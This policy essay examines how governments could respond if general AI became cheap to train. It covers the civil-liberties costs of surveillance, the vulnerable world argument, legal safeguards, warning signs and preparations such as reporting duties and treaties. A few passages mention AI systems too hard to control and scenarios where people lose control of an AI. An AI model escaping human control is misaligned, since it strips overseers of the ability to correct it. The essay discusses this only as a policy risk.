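The usual argument for defences is that defenders can run the same AI on far more chips than attackers. This is convincing for software, where a company can test and fix a program many times a day, but less so for vaccines. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Most of that time went on trials and manufacturing. Running many more copies of a very capable AI might shorten the trials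 a little, but people would still need time to develop immunity.

Governments can prepare some biological defences before they know what the threat is. They could stockpile good masks, filter the air in public buildings and search sewage for unfamiliar genetic sequences that are becoming more common. Gronvall wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines prevention with plans for detecting an attack, tracing its source and recovering from it. Such measures could make many attacks less deadly, although a superhuman system might find an attack that avoids them all.

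Using the same AI for defence also assumes that defenders can trust it. Pilz and colleagues concede that an AI too hard to control would be hard to use for defence. If nobody knows how to design a safe reward function for a brain-like system, a company that ran a million copies to protect everyone else could cause the disaster itself. A careful company would wait, which would let a reckless group get further ahead. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare ways of halting particular kinds of research in case defence is not enough.

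## What would these measures cost in civil liberties?

Where defences fall short, governments will be tempted to watch more people more closely. How much freedom people lose depends mainly on what governments have to watch. If the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips were all in data centres of 100,000 chips each, inspectors would have about 200 sites to visit. They could inspect them openly, and the owners would be companies with lawyers. In each later row of the table, governments would have to watch more people who have done nothing wrong.

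| What governments watch | Rough number | What watching involves |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres with 100,000 chips | 200 | Announced inspections |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | A register and interviews |
| People at top AI conferences | 70,000 | Checks on jobs, travel and publications |
| People who might try a published method | 8 million | Searching messages, purchases and code for suspects |
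| Phones and computers | 8 billion | Software on each device that checks what it runs |

Surveillance also becomes more intrusive. An inspector can learn a lot about a data centre from its chips and electricity use, but finding out what a researcher is working on means reading what they write.

### Chips as a regulated product

Scott Alexander's July 2026 essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A's chip rules with American controls on medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database. Doctors and patients find these rules exasperating, but the rules have not produced a police state. Alexander expects chip rules to raise prices by perhaps a few per cent and to make the AI chip industry, now about average, one of the most annoying in America to work in.

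He separates the direct harm of a rule from the harm done by enforcing it. The ban on cocaine stops people from enjoying it, but it also led to no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and drug cartels. He thinks chip rules would have few such side effects because a few big companies make and buy the chips. An H100 costs about $40,000, so nobody owns one unintentionally, and ordinary devices are a poor substitute.

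At the consumer-hardware stage, only part of this remains true. A few factories would still make the chips, but inspectors at a factory could not tell what a customer does with a gaming card. The dangerous equipment would already be in people's homes, and the offence would be using it in a particular way. Cocaine would be a better comparison than Xanax, because the police would have to rely on informants and searches, though they could not use dogs to detect illegal training as they do to detect cocaine.

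Alexander also points out that people already accept a lot of monitoring. American banks know whom their customers pay, and OpenAI's staff have debated whether to report a user to the police. This is a fair reply to anyone who objects only to new rules. But existing monitoring makes it easier for a government to add more. Scher and colleagues want far stricter chip controls than Alexander describes, but they doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they call such monitoring "certainly not morally desirable".

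### Speech and inquiry

A ban on publishing a training method would restrict speech more than any other measure. American courts presume that prior restraint, which means stopping speech before it is published, is unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them. If a law instead punishes people for what they have published, the government must normally show that it has a compelling reason and that no milder rule would work. Courts have not settled how far these rules protect computer code, as the encryption cases showed.

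The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights in 46 countries, is more willing to balance speech against security. A restriction must have a clear basis in law, serve a legitimate aim such as national security, and be "necessary in a democratic society", which includes being proportionate. In 1991, the court considered British injunctions that stopped newspapers from reporting a former intelligence officer's memoirs. It accepted the injunctions until the book appeared in the United States, but not afterwards, because the contents were no longer secret. A European government might therefore be able to delay publication of a dangerous method, but it would probably lose its case once somebody had posted the method abroad.

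### Evidence that surveillance silences people

Surveillance can restrict speech even if nothing is banned, because people may avoid reading or writing about a subject if they think someone is watching. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. The Supreme Court dismissed challenges to surveillance in 1972 and 2013 partly because it considered such effects too speculative.

Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency in June 2013 let researchers measure the chilling effects of surveillance. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects from a government list of terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The data covered 32 months and 81 million page views. Average monthly views were 19.5% lower after the leaks than before.

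Penney then used a statistical model to separate the sudden change from the existing trend. He left out the article on Hamas, because fighting in Gaza had twice caused large spikes in its readership. Views of the other articles fell immediately by just under 25%. They had been growing by about 41,000 a month and then began shrinking by 26,000 a month. However, views of all English Wikipedia articles also fell by 15% that June, so only about 10 percentage points of the drop were specific to terrorism. Views of articles on infrastructure, which readers should have no reason to fear viewing, fell by 2%, a change too small to be statistically significant.

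The comparison groups make a chilling effect the most likely explanation, but the size of the effect is less certain. The study has only 32 monthly totals and one event. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks, which would exaggerate the fall.

A randomised experiment avoids that problem. Festic, Büchi and colleagues, in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks in 2023. Each prompt contained a news article on a sensitive topic, and the researchers randomised whether it mentioned data collection. When it did, people's comfort with sharing an opinion fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and the odds that they felt comfortable searching for information on the topic fell by 13%. These effects are small, but reading about data collection is much milder than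 knowing that the police can see your screen. People who saw more articles mentioning data collection were not consistently less comfortable overall.

Other results are mixed. Festic and colleagues cite a study of more than 7 million Facebook comments that found little sign of self-censorship after Germany passed a law against online hate speech. In *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, Karpa (2026) reports a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, which has an authoritarian government. Karpa concludes that surveillance chills political speech because it shows people that the state can punish them.

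If monitoring of AI research had similar effects, it would mostly deter people who pose no threat, because someone determined to train a dangerous system would keep reading. A student who wanted to study reward functions, for example, might choose another subject.

### Privacy

Monitoring home computers would be the greatest intrusion on privacy. Under the Fourth Amendment, American police usually need a warrant to search a home, and a judge will issue one only with probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. In 2001, the Supreme Court applied this rule to agents who had used a thermal imager to detect the heat of marijuana-growing lamps in an Oregon house. The same rule would apply to agents looking for the heat of sixteen H100s in a garage.

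Records that a company holds, such as electricity bills, have traditionally had less legal protection. But in 2018, the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of a suspect's phone-location records, even though the phone company already had them. Laptops that reported their location to the government would raise the same problem for every owner.

The European Court of Human Rights asks whether surveillance is lawful and proportionate, as it does with limits on speech. In 2021, it accepted that governments may intercept communications in bulk but ruled against Britain's system, partly because no independent body had authorised the interception. In 2024, it ruled that Russia could not make the messaging service Telegram weaken encryption for all its users to read the messages of a few. A rule that made every home computer inspect its owner's files would probably fail for a similar reason,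 unless the government could prove an extreme danger.

### Movement and work

Exit bans like China's would restrict researchers' movement more than any other measure. In 1964, the US Supreme Court struck down a law that denied passports to members of communist organisations, because it applied regardless of why they were travelling. In 1981, the Court let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's staff abroad. An American government could therefore probably block travel by one researcher who planned to hand a method to a hostile state, but not by everyone on a register of 5,000 names.

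In 2006, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a Russian travel ban on a man who had worked for a state rocket-design bureau. It noted that he could pass on his secrets without leaving the country, which would be even easier with a training method short enough to email.

Limits on work are easier to defend in the United States, where courts uphold most occupational licensing if the government has any rational reason for it. Europe is somewhat stricter. In 2004, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a Lithuanian law that kept former KGB officers out of many private-sector jobs.

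### Due process

Due process means that the state must follow fair procedures before it punishes someone or takes something from them. Acting on secret or automated suspicion would strain due process most. In the earlier screening example, fewer than 2% of the flagged groups were guilty, so no American judge should treat a flag from such a system as probable cause for a search.

Officials might instead suspend a flagged researcher's licence or access to chips, which does not require a criminal trial. American courts would weigh what the researcher stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how much additional safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's needs. A 98% error rate would weigh heavily against the government, as would the threat of mass death in its favour. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2009 that Britain had to give terrorism suspects detained on secret evidence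 enough information about the allegations to answer them. Telling a researcher only that a classifier flagged their electricity use would hardly meet that standard.

### Equal treatment

Rules based on nationality are the clearest threat to equal treatment. American courts are very suspicious of laws that classify people by race or ancestry, but they defer to the federal government on immigration. In 2018, the Supreme Court upheld President Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, so visa bans and deemed-export rules would probably survive. A rule that never mentions nationality but mostly affects Chinese researchers violates the Constitution only if officials intended to discriminate, which is hard to prove. The China Initiative showed how much fear prosecutions can cause even without an explicit rule. The European Court of Human Rights requires "very weighty reasons"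 for treating people differently solely because of their nationality.

Surveillance may also silence some groups more than others. Penney's Slate article *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017) describes a survey of more than 1,200 American adults which suggested that women and young people may be affected more. Festic and colleagues found that women were generally less comfortable than men speaking and searching online, but did not find that mentions of data collection had a greater effect on women.

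### The vulnerable world argument

The best-known case for accepting mass surveillance comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in 2019, imagines that a nuclear bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. His argument has five steps:

1. If technology keeps advancing, someone may eventually discover an easy way for a small group to cause mass destruction. Bostrom calls this a "black ball", drawn from an urn of possible inventions.
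2. Nobody can undo the discovery, and the materials may be too common to remove.
3. A few people would use it even at terrible cost to themselves. Bostrom thinks they plausibly number more than one in a million.
4. States cannot now watch their citizens closely enough to stop every such attempt.
5. No global authority can make all states do so, and a single unwilling state could be enough for disaster.

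If all five are true, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless governments gain much stronger powers of policing and cooperation. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or the loss of half the world's economic output for more than a decade. He describes one possible form of this policing, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

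Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true and does not say whether such a system would be worth its dangers. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

General AI that anyone could train at home would satisfy the second step. The essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* disputes the third, arguing that few people want a global catastrophe. If one in a million of the 8 million people who might try a published method wanted one, that would be only eight people. But if nobody knows how to make such a system safe, someone who only wanted to make money could cause a disaster with it, so the number of careless people matters too.

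The case for surveillance is weaker on whether it would work. Bostrom says this depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, and on whether officers can see the preparations and tell them apart from innocent activity. Someone training an AI at home would look like a student doing homework, typing for a while and then waiting. Cameras could not tell the two apart, so the system would have to read the code and recognise a dangerous algorithm that nobody had seen before. It could miss the algorithm even if people gave up nearly all their privacy. Surveillance would be better at catching later steps, such as growing a virus.

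### Which path leads to tyranny?

The main objection, which Bostrom himself raises, is that total surveillance could help a despot prevent rebellion, and that political progress might end for good if the wrong people captured a world government. In a democracy, opponents of a bad policy can normally organise to correct it, but an effective surveillance state could stop them.

The danger also accumulates, because a published method stays public and the surveillance might have to continue until a defence exists. If the chance that a tyrant captures the surveillance system is only 0.1% a year, the chance over a century is 9.5%. Someone who thinks surveillance would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points over that century should hesitate to support it, unless they consider permanent tyranny much less bad than catastrophe.

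Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse their treaty's tracking of chips and researchers, but reply that leaving AI alone is more likely to end in tyranny. Without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight. If its developers managed to control it, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled economic and military power. A halt would give society time to build institutions that could prevent this.

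This is a good argument for inspecting large data centres, where the power would be concentrated and few citizens would notice the inspectors, but a weaker one for watching homes. If anyone could train a powerful AI on a gaming card, the knowledge would be spread among many people, although companies with more chips could still run far more copies. A government that monitored everyone else could also build the system for itself in secret. Alexander similarly worries that a less idealistic government could adopt Plan A's ban on new open models, which concentrates power, without its requirement to publish algorithms, which spreads it.

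### Safeguards

**Warrants** work well once there is a suspect. Evidence that someone bought sixteen H100s and hid the purchase might help persuade a judge to issue one. But when consumer hardware is enough to train general AI, the police would want to search in order to find suspects, which the warrant requirement exists to prevent.

American intelligence law shows what can happen without one. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies demand the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies, which also collects messages from Americans who write to them. *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* (Eddington, 2026) reports that the FBI ran up to 3.4 million warrantless searches of this material for Americans' communications in 2021. Its targets included protesters, journalists and members of Congress. In January 2025, a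 federal trial court became the first to rule that such searches ordinarily violate the Fourth Amendment. The case was still on appeal in April 2026.

**Narrow scope** would limit a power to a specific danger. Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as destroying a city. Section 702 is also narrow on paper, since agencies may target only foreigners abroad. AI rules would have to ban using the collected data for any other purpose, including ordinary criminal cases, and courts would have to exclude evidence obtained by breaking the ban.

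**Automated review** could let a machine read everything and show people only violations. Scher suggests this for companies' code, but warns that without adequate safeguards some monitoring tools could serve political repression. American law has a parallel in police dogs. The Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that a dog may sniff a car during a lawful traffic stop without a warrant, because the sniff reveals only contraband. In 2013, it ruled that bringing a dog to the front door of a house is a search. Courts might therefore accept automated review at a licensed laboratory but not on a home computer. The European court counts even the automated stages of bulk interception as an interference with privacy. Unlike a dog, software that detects training code could be updated to detect political pamphlets, so outsiders would have to inspect every version.

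**Outside oversight** needs independent people and access to the courts. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, asked whether surveillance under Section 702 had chilled speech. Eddington reports that the government replied it had not checked because it had "no reliable way to do so". In January 2025, President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum. American courts often cannot provide oversight instead, because people have to show that secret surveillance affected them before they can sue. The European court sometimes hears such cases without that proof. That would be a better rule for AI monitoring as well.

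**Expiry dates** force lawmakers to reconsider a power, but they may not end it. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after months of short extensions. Guariglia (2026), in *The 702 Ultimatum*, urged Congress to use the deadline to demand a warrant requirement. Collection continued after the lapse because a special court had approved another year of it in March, and under the law that approval stays valid until it expires (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*; *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). A month later, Congress seemed in no hurry to act, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). By November, supporters were trying to renew the power through the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority, which would probably reform it, took over (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through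 Warrantless Spying*).

A stricter law on AI monitoring would stop collection on the day it expired and require officials to delete the data they held, so people would get their privacy back if Congress did nothing.

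## What has to be in place before compute controls fail?

Good rules take time to write. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but its duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. If someone found a way to train general AI with little computing power tomorrow, a government that had not prepared would have to improvise emergency powers or do nothing. Deciding what to prepare is easier if we know which kinds of control a government could regain later and which it would lose permanently.

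### What governments could lose for good

Barnett's *The Closing Window* describes 15 ways governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. It sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | – | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Tampering with chip monitoring |
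| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI | Training spread over many small clusters; failed research restrictions | – |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can run without people | – | – |
| Politics | – | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

These ratings are judgements, but the pattern is plausible. Governments can search for smuggled chips or reverse their decisions about inspections, but nobody can recall an algorithm or a model once others have copied it.

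The third row means compute controls could fail while training is still expensive. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also make many copies during training, so a company that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a foreign government that no copies remained. One leak could give small groups an ability years before they could afford to train a model that has it.

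### Which recommendations survive cheap training

Three of Barnett's five recommendations concern hardware. Governments should track existing AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, and develop ways to tell what chips are doing. The other two are to track what AI systems can do, at home and abroad, and to start talks between the United States and China.

Chip tracking and monitoring lose most of their value against small projects once a few dozen chips are enough to train general AI. Barnett's suggestion to limit direct sales to small buyers and steer them towards cloud providers would become more useful at that stage, because a group that needed 32 chips would have to rent them from a company that knew who it was. However, universities would lose the right to own their equipment, and the measure would stop working once gaming cards were enough.

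Tracking AI capabilities and talking to China would still be possible if training took little computing power, but both would need to change. Reports from large companies would not cover a small laboratory with a new method, and exchanging data-centre locations with China would not reveal one.

While compute controls still work, they mainly provide time, by holding back the largest training runs and keeping the most capable systems inside companies that officials can identify. Barnett thinks governments that want to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need to restrict research as well. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want countries to build an "Off Switch", meaning the legal, technical and institutional means to halt AI development, before they decide whether to use it. Their agenda lists about 400 research questions, including which means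 of control exist besides computing power and security.

### Warning signs

Governments could also agree in advance on observable signs that would trigger stronger measures. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recommends this over planning for whichever risk seems most likely. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that spread without symptoms. Britain's national security risk assessment still leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that superintelligence was 5 to 25 years away, so an assessor who agreed would have had to leave it out.

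The most obvious sign is a fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed test score. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a public dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, tracks capabilities, training compute and software efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts results from many tests on one scale, compares them with each model's training compute and release date, and finds that the compute needed fell about 6-fold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a 60-fold annual fall. It counts only models that reached a given level with less compute than any before them, and it averages the trends using subjective weights. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change such estimates by nearly a factor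 of ten.

An alarm would therefore be more reliable if it were tied to the least compute known to have produced a particular dangerous ability, rather than to a trend. Suppose the alarm sounds when someone trains a model with that ability using 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 100 times what 32 H100s can perform in a hundred days. A small group could then catch up in about four years if the compute needed fell 3-fold a year, in 31 months if it fell 6-fold a year, and in 13 months if it fell 60-fold a year. America's new DNA rules take 29 months from the president's order to full effect, which would be soon enough in the first two cases but not the third.

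OpenAI and Anthropic now also publish their pretraining loss. According to Kaplan, Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such limits could help pace the largest companies, but they would give poor warning of brain-like AI, because a system that did not learn by predicting text would have no comparable loss. Davidson asks AI companies to publish more data on algorithmic progress, to help judge whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development. If the data also covered small training runs, officials could see how much of each compute saving a small group could use.

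A more specific sign of brain-like AI would be a system that learned from about as much data as a person does. Nobody appears to publish a regular measure of this for general ability. The closest is the BabyLM Challenge, an academic contest begun in 2023 that limits entrants to 100 million words, roughly what a child encounters by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 100,000 times as much text. But BabyLM mostly tests grammar and language comprehension. Success in a narrow area can also be misleading. In 2021, a program called EfficientZero beat human testers' scores on the median game in a set of Atari video games after about two hours of play on each, and no general AI followed. Officials should worry more if a single system, starting untrained, learned many unrelated skills this quickly.

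The remaining sign is that small groups match large ones. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* analyses the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest in which Keller Jordan tested the optimiser Muon. The record time for reaching the contest's target loss fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under three minutes in January 2025. But the models are about the size of the smallest GPT-2, so the contest provides little evidence about dangerous abilities.

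A government institute could measure this directly. Once a year, it could give a small team 32 H100s for a hundred days and compare the resulting model with those of large companies. At the rental price of $3.40 an hour per chip, the computing would cost about $260,000. The institute could publish the scores and keep any new method to itself.

All these signs could change faster if AI speeds up the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study of Anthropic, in which METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. A government that wanted to use this as a warning sign would need its own right of access to the data.

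None of these measures would reliably catch a sudden discovery. A start-up could keep its results secret, and the first public sign of a new method might be the paper that describes it. Governments therefore cannot safely wait for a warning before starting on measures that take years to introduce, though they can wait before using quicker ones.

### What to prepare first

In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from LawAI, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend freely on the ability to regulate later. They oppose a treaty banning frontier AI development, while Barnett's organisation wants one. Both still recommend reporting duties, whistleblower protection and sharing information between governments, so these are good measures to start with. The table sorts the main preparations by what they cost and how easily a government could undo them.

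| Preparation | Main cost | Ease of undoing it | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Some staff time at each laboratory | Easy | Now |
| Whistleblower channels | Occasional frivolous claims | Easy | Now |
| Contacts with experts | Salaries and fees | Easy | Now |
| Treaty drafts | Diplomats' time | Easy before signature | Now |
| Definitions not tied to FLOP | More discretion for officials | Fairly easy | Now |
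| Research licences | Delay, mostly for small laboratories | Moderate | Draft now, use after a warning sign |
| Bans on research or publication | Lost science and free speech | Hard | After evidence of a specific dangerous method |
| Monitoring of individuals | Privacy of people who have done nothing wrong | Very hard | Only with evidence, and under a warrant |

**Reporting duties** can be very light. Winter and Bullock estimate that the Biden administration's proposed rule would have required about five companies to send officials one email every few months. A new duty should depend on results instead of compute, so that it covers training that uses little compute. It could use the same trigger as a research licence.

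**Whistleblower law** can leave people who report a dangerous method unprotected, because finding one is usually legal. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing those risks. EU law generally protects reports of illegal conduct, but not reports of dangers that are legal. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover anyone who told the appropriate agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, even if no one had broken a law.

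**Experts** are hard for governments to hire because AI companies pay more. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of specialists from private companies whom officials could call in an emergency. For brain-like AI, the corps would need neuroscientists as well as language-model engineers. The purpose of contact between experts and officials is to ensure that a researcher with an alarming result knows whom to call. It should be voluntary, because a compulsory register might discourage researchers from calling.

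**Treaty drafting** needs to start early because negotiations are slow. The United States and the Soviet Union began the START talks on nuclear weapons in 1982 and signed a treaty in 1991. Barnett cites START as evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. A smaller first step would be for rivals to agree on how to warn each other of a dangerous discovery.

**Legal definitions** go out of date quickly if lawmakers write a number into a statute. The final version of SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months, DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1. They would let an agency update the definition, which is faster than passing a new law. Voters have less control over agencies than over legislatures, so the law would have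 to limit how the agency uses this power. The law should also let the agency lower a threshold, which the July text of the FRONTIER Act does not do.

A small pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives some support for starting with institutions. They rated the abilities a government would need in a range of AI crises. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy they considered. They judged that governments could not use most of the abilities in time without preparation. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI, 12 of the 13 abilities they rated had no substitute. But the researchers did the rating themselves and covered only 13 of 65 abilities, so they treat the ranking as tentative.

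### Acting early or waiting

One argument for waiting is that governments have a poor record of predicting technology. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Rules also tend to outlast the reasons for them. If nobody ever finds a brain-like method, a country that restricted research on the cortex would have lost medical knowledge without any benefit, and officials might keep the new powers anyway.

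Even building capacity carries some of this risk. Bullock (2026) acknowledges the worry that agencies with new tools will imagine problems to use them on. He accepts that some abuse is possible but expects well-informed regulators to act more precisely. A reader replied that the Supreme Court had just ended the FTC's political independence, which makes it harder to keep expert staff who can disagree with a president. Reporting duties would therefore be safer if Congress and independent auditors could also see the reports.

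Winter and Bullock leave new emergency powers off their list for a similar reason. The US government appeared to them to be misusing such powers in 2026 to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract dispute with the Department of War.

Those who want to act early reply that proof may come too late. Barnett argues that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model could start a dangerous acceleration in AI research. Restraint will also become harder as people and businesses come to depend on AI. Waiting does not guarantee mild laws, either. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

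An invented example shows how delay raises the risk of being unprepared. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone finds a way to train dangerous AI with little computing power, and that preparations take three years. If a government starts now, there is a 14% chance that the method arrives before the government is ready. If it waits five years before starting, the chance is 34%. For measures that cost little and are easy to repeal, such as reporting duties, that difference justifies starting now even if the true probability is much lower.

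The same calculation does not justify an early ban, which would have to cover a lot of harmless research because nobody yet knows which algorithm to forbid. A ban would be most useful between discovery and publication, which might be months or only days apart. Congress could prepare by drafting a narrow power to delay publication that would need a judge's approval and soon expire. This power would work only if the reporting duties and whistleblower channels were already in place, so that officials heard of the method in time.
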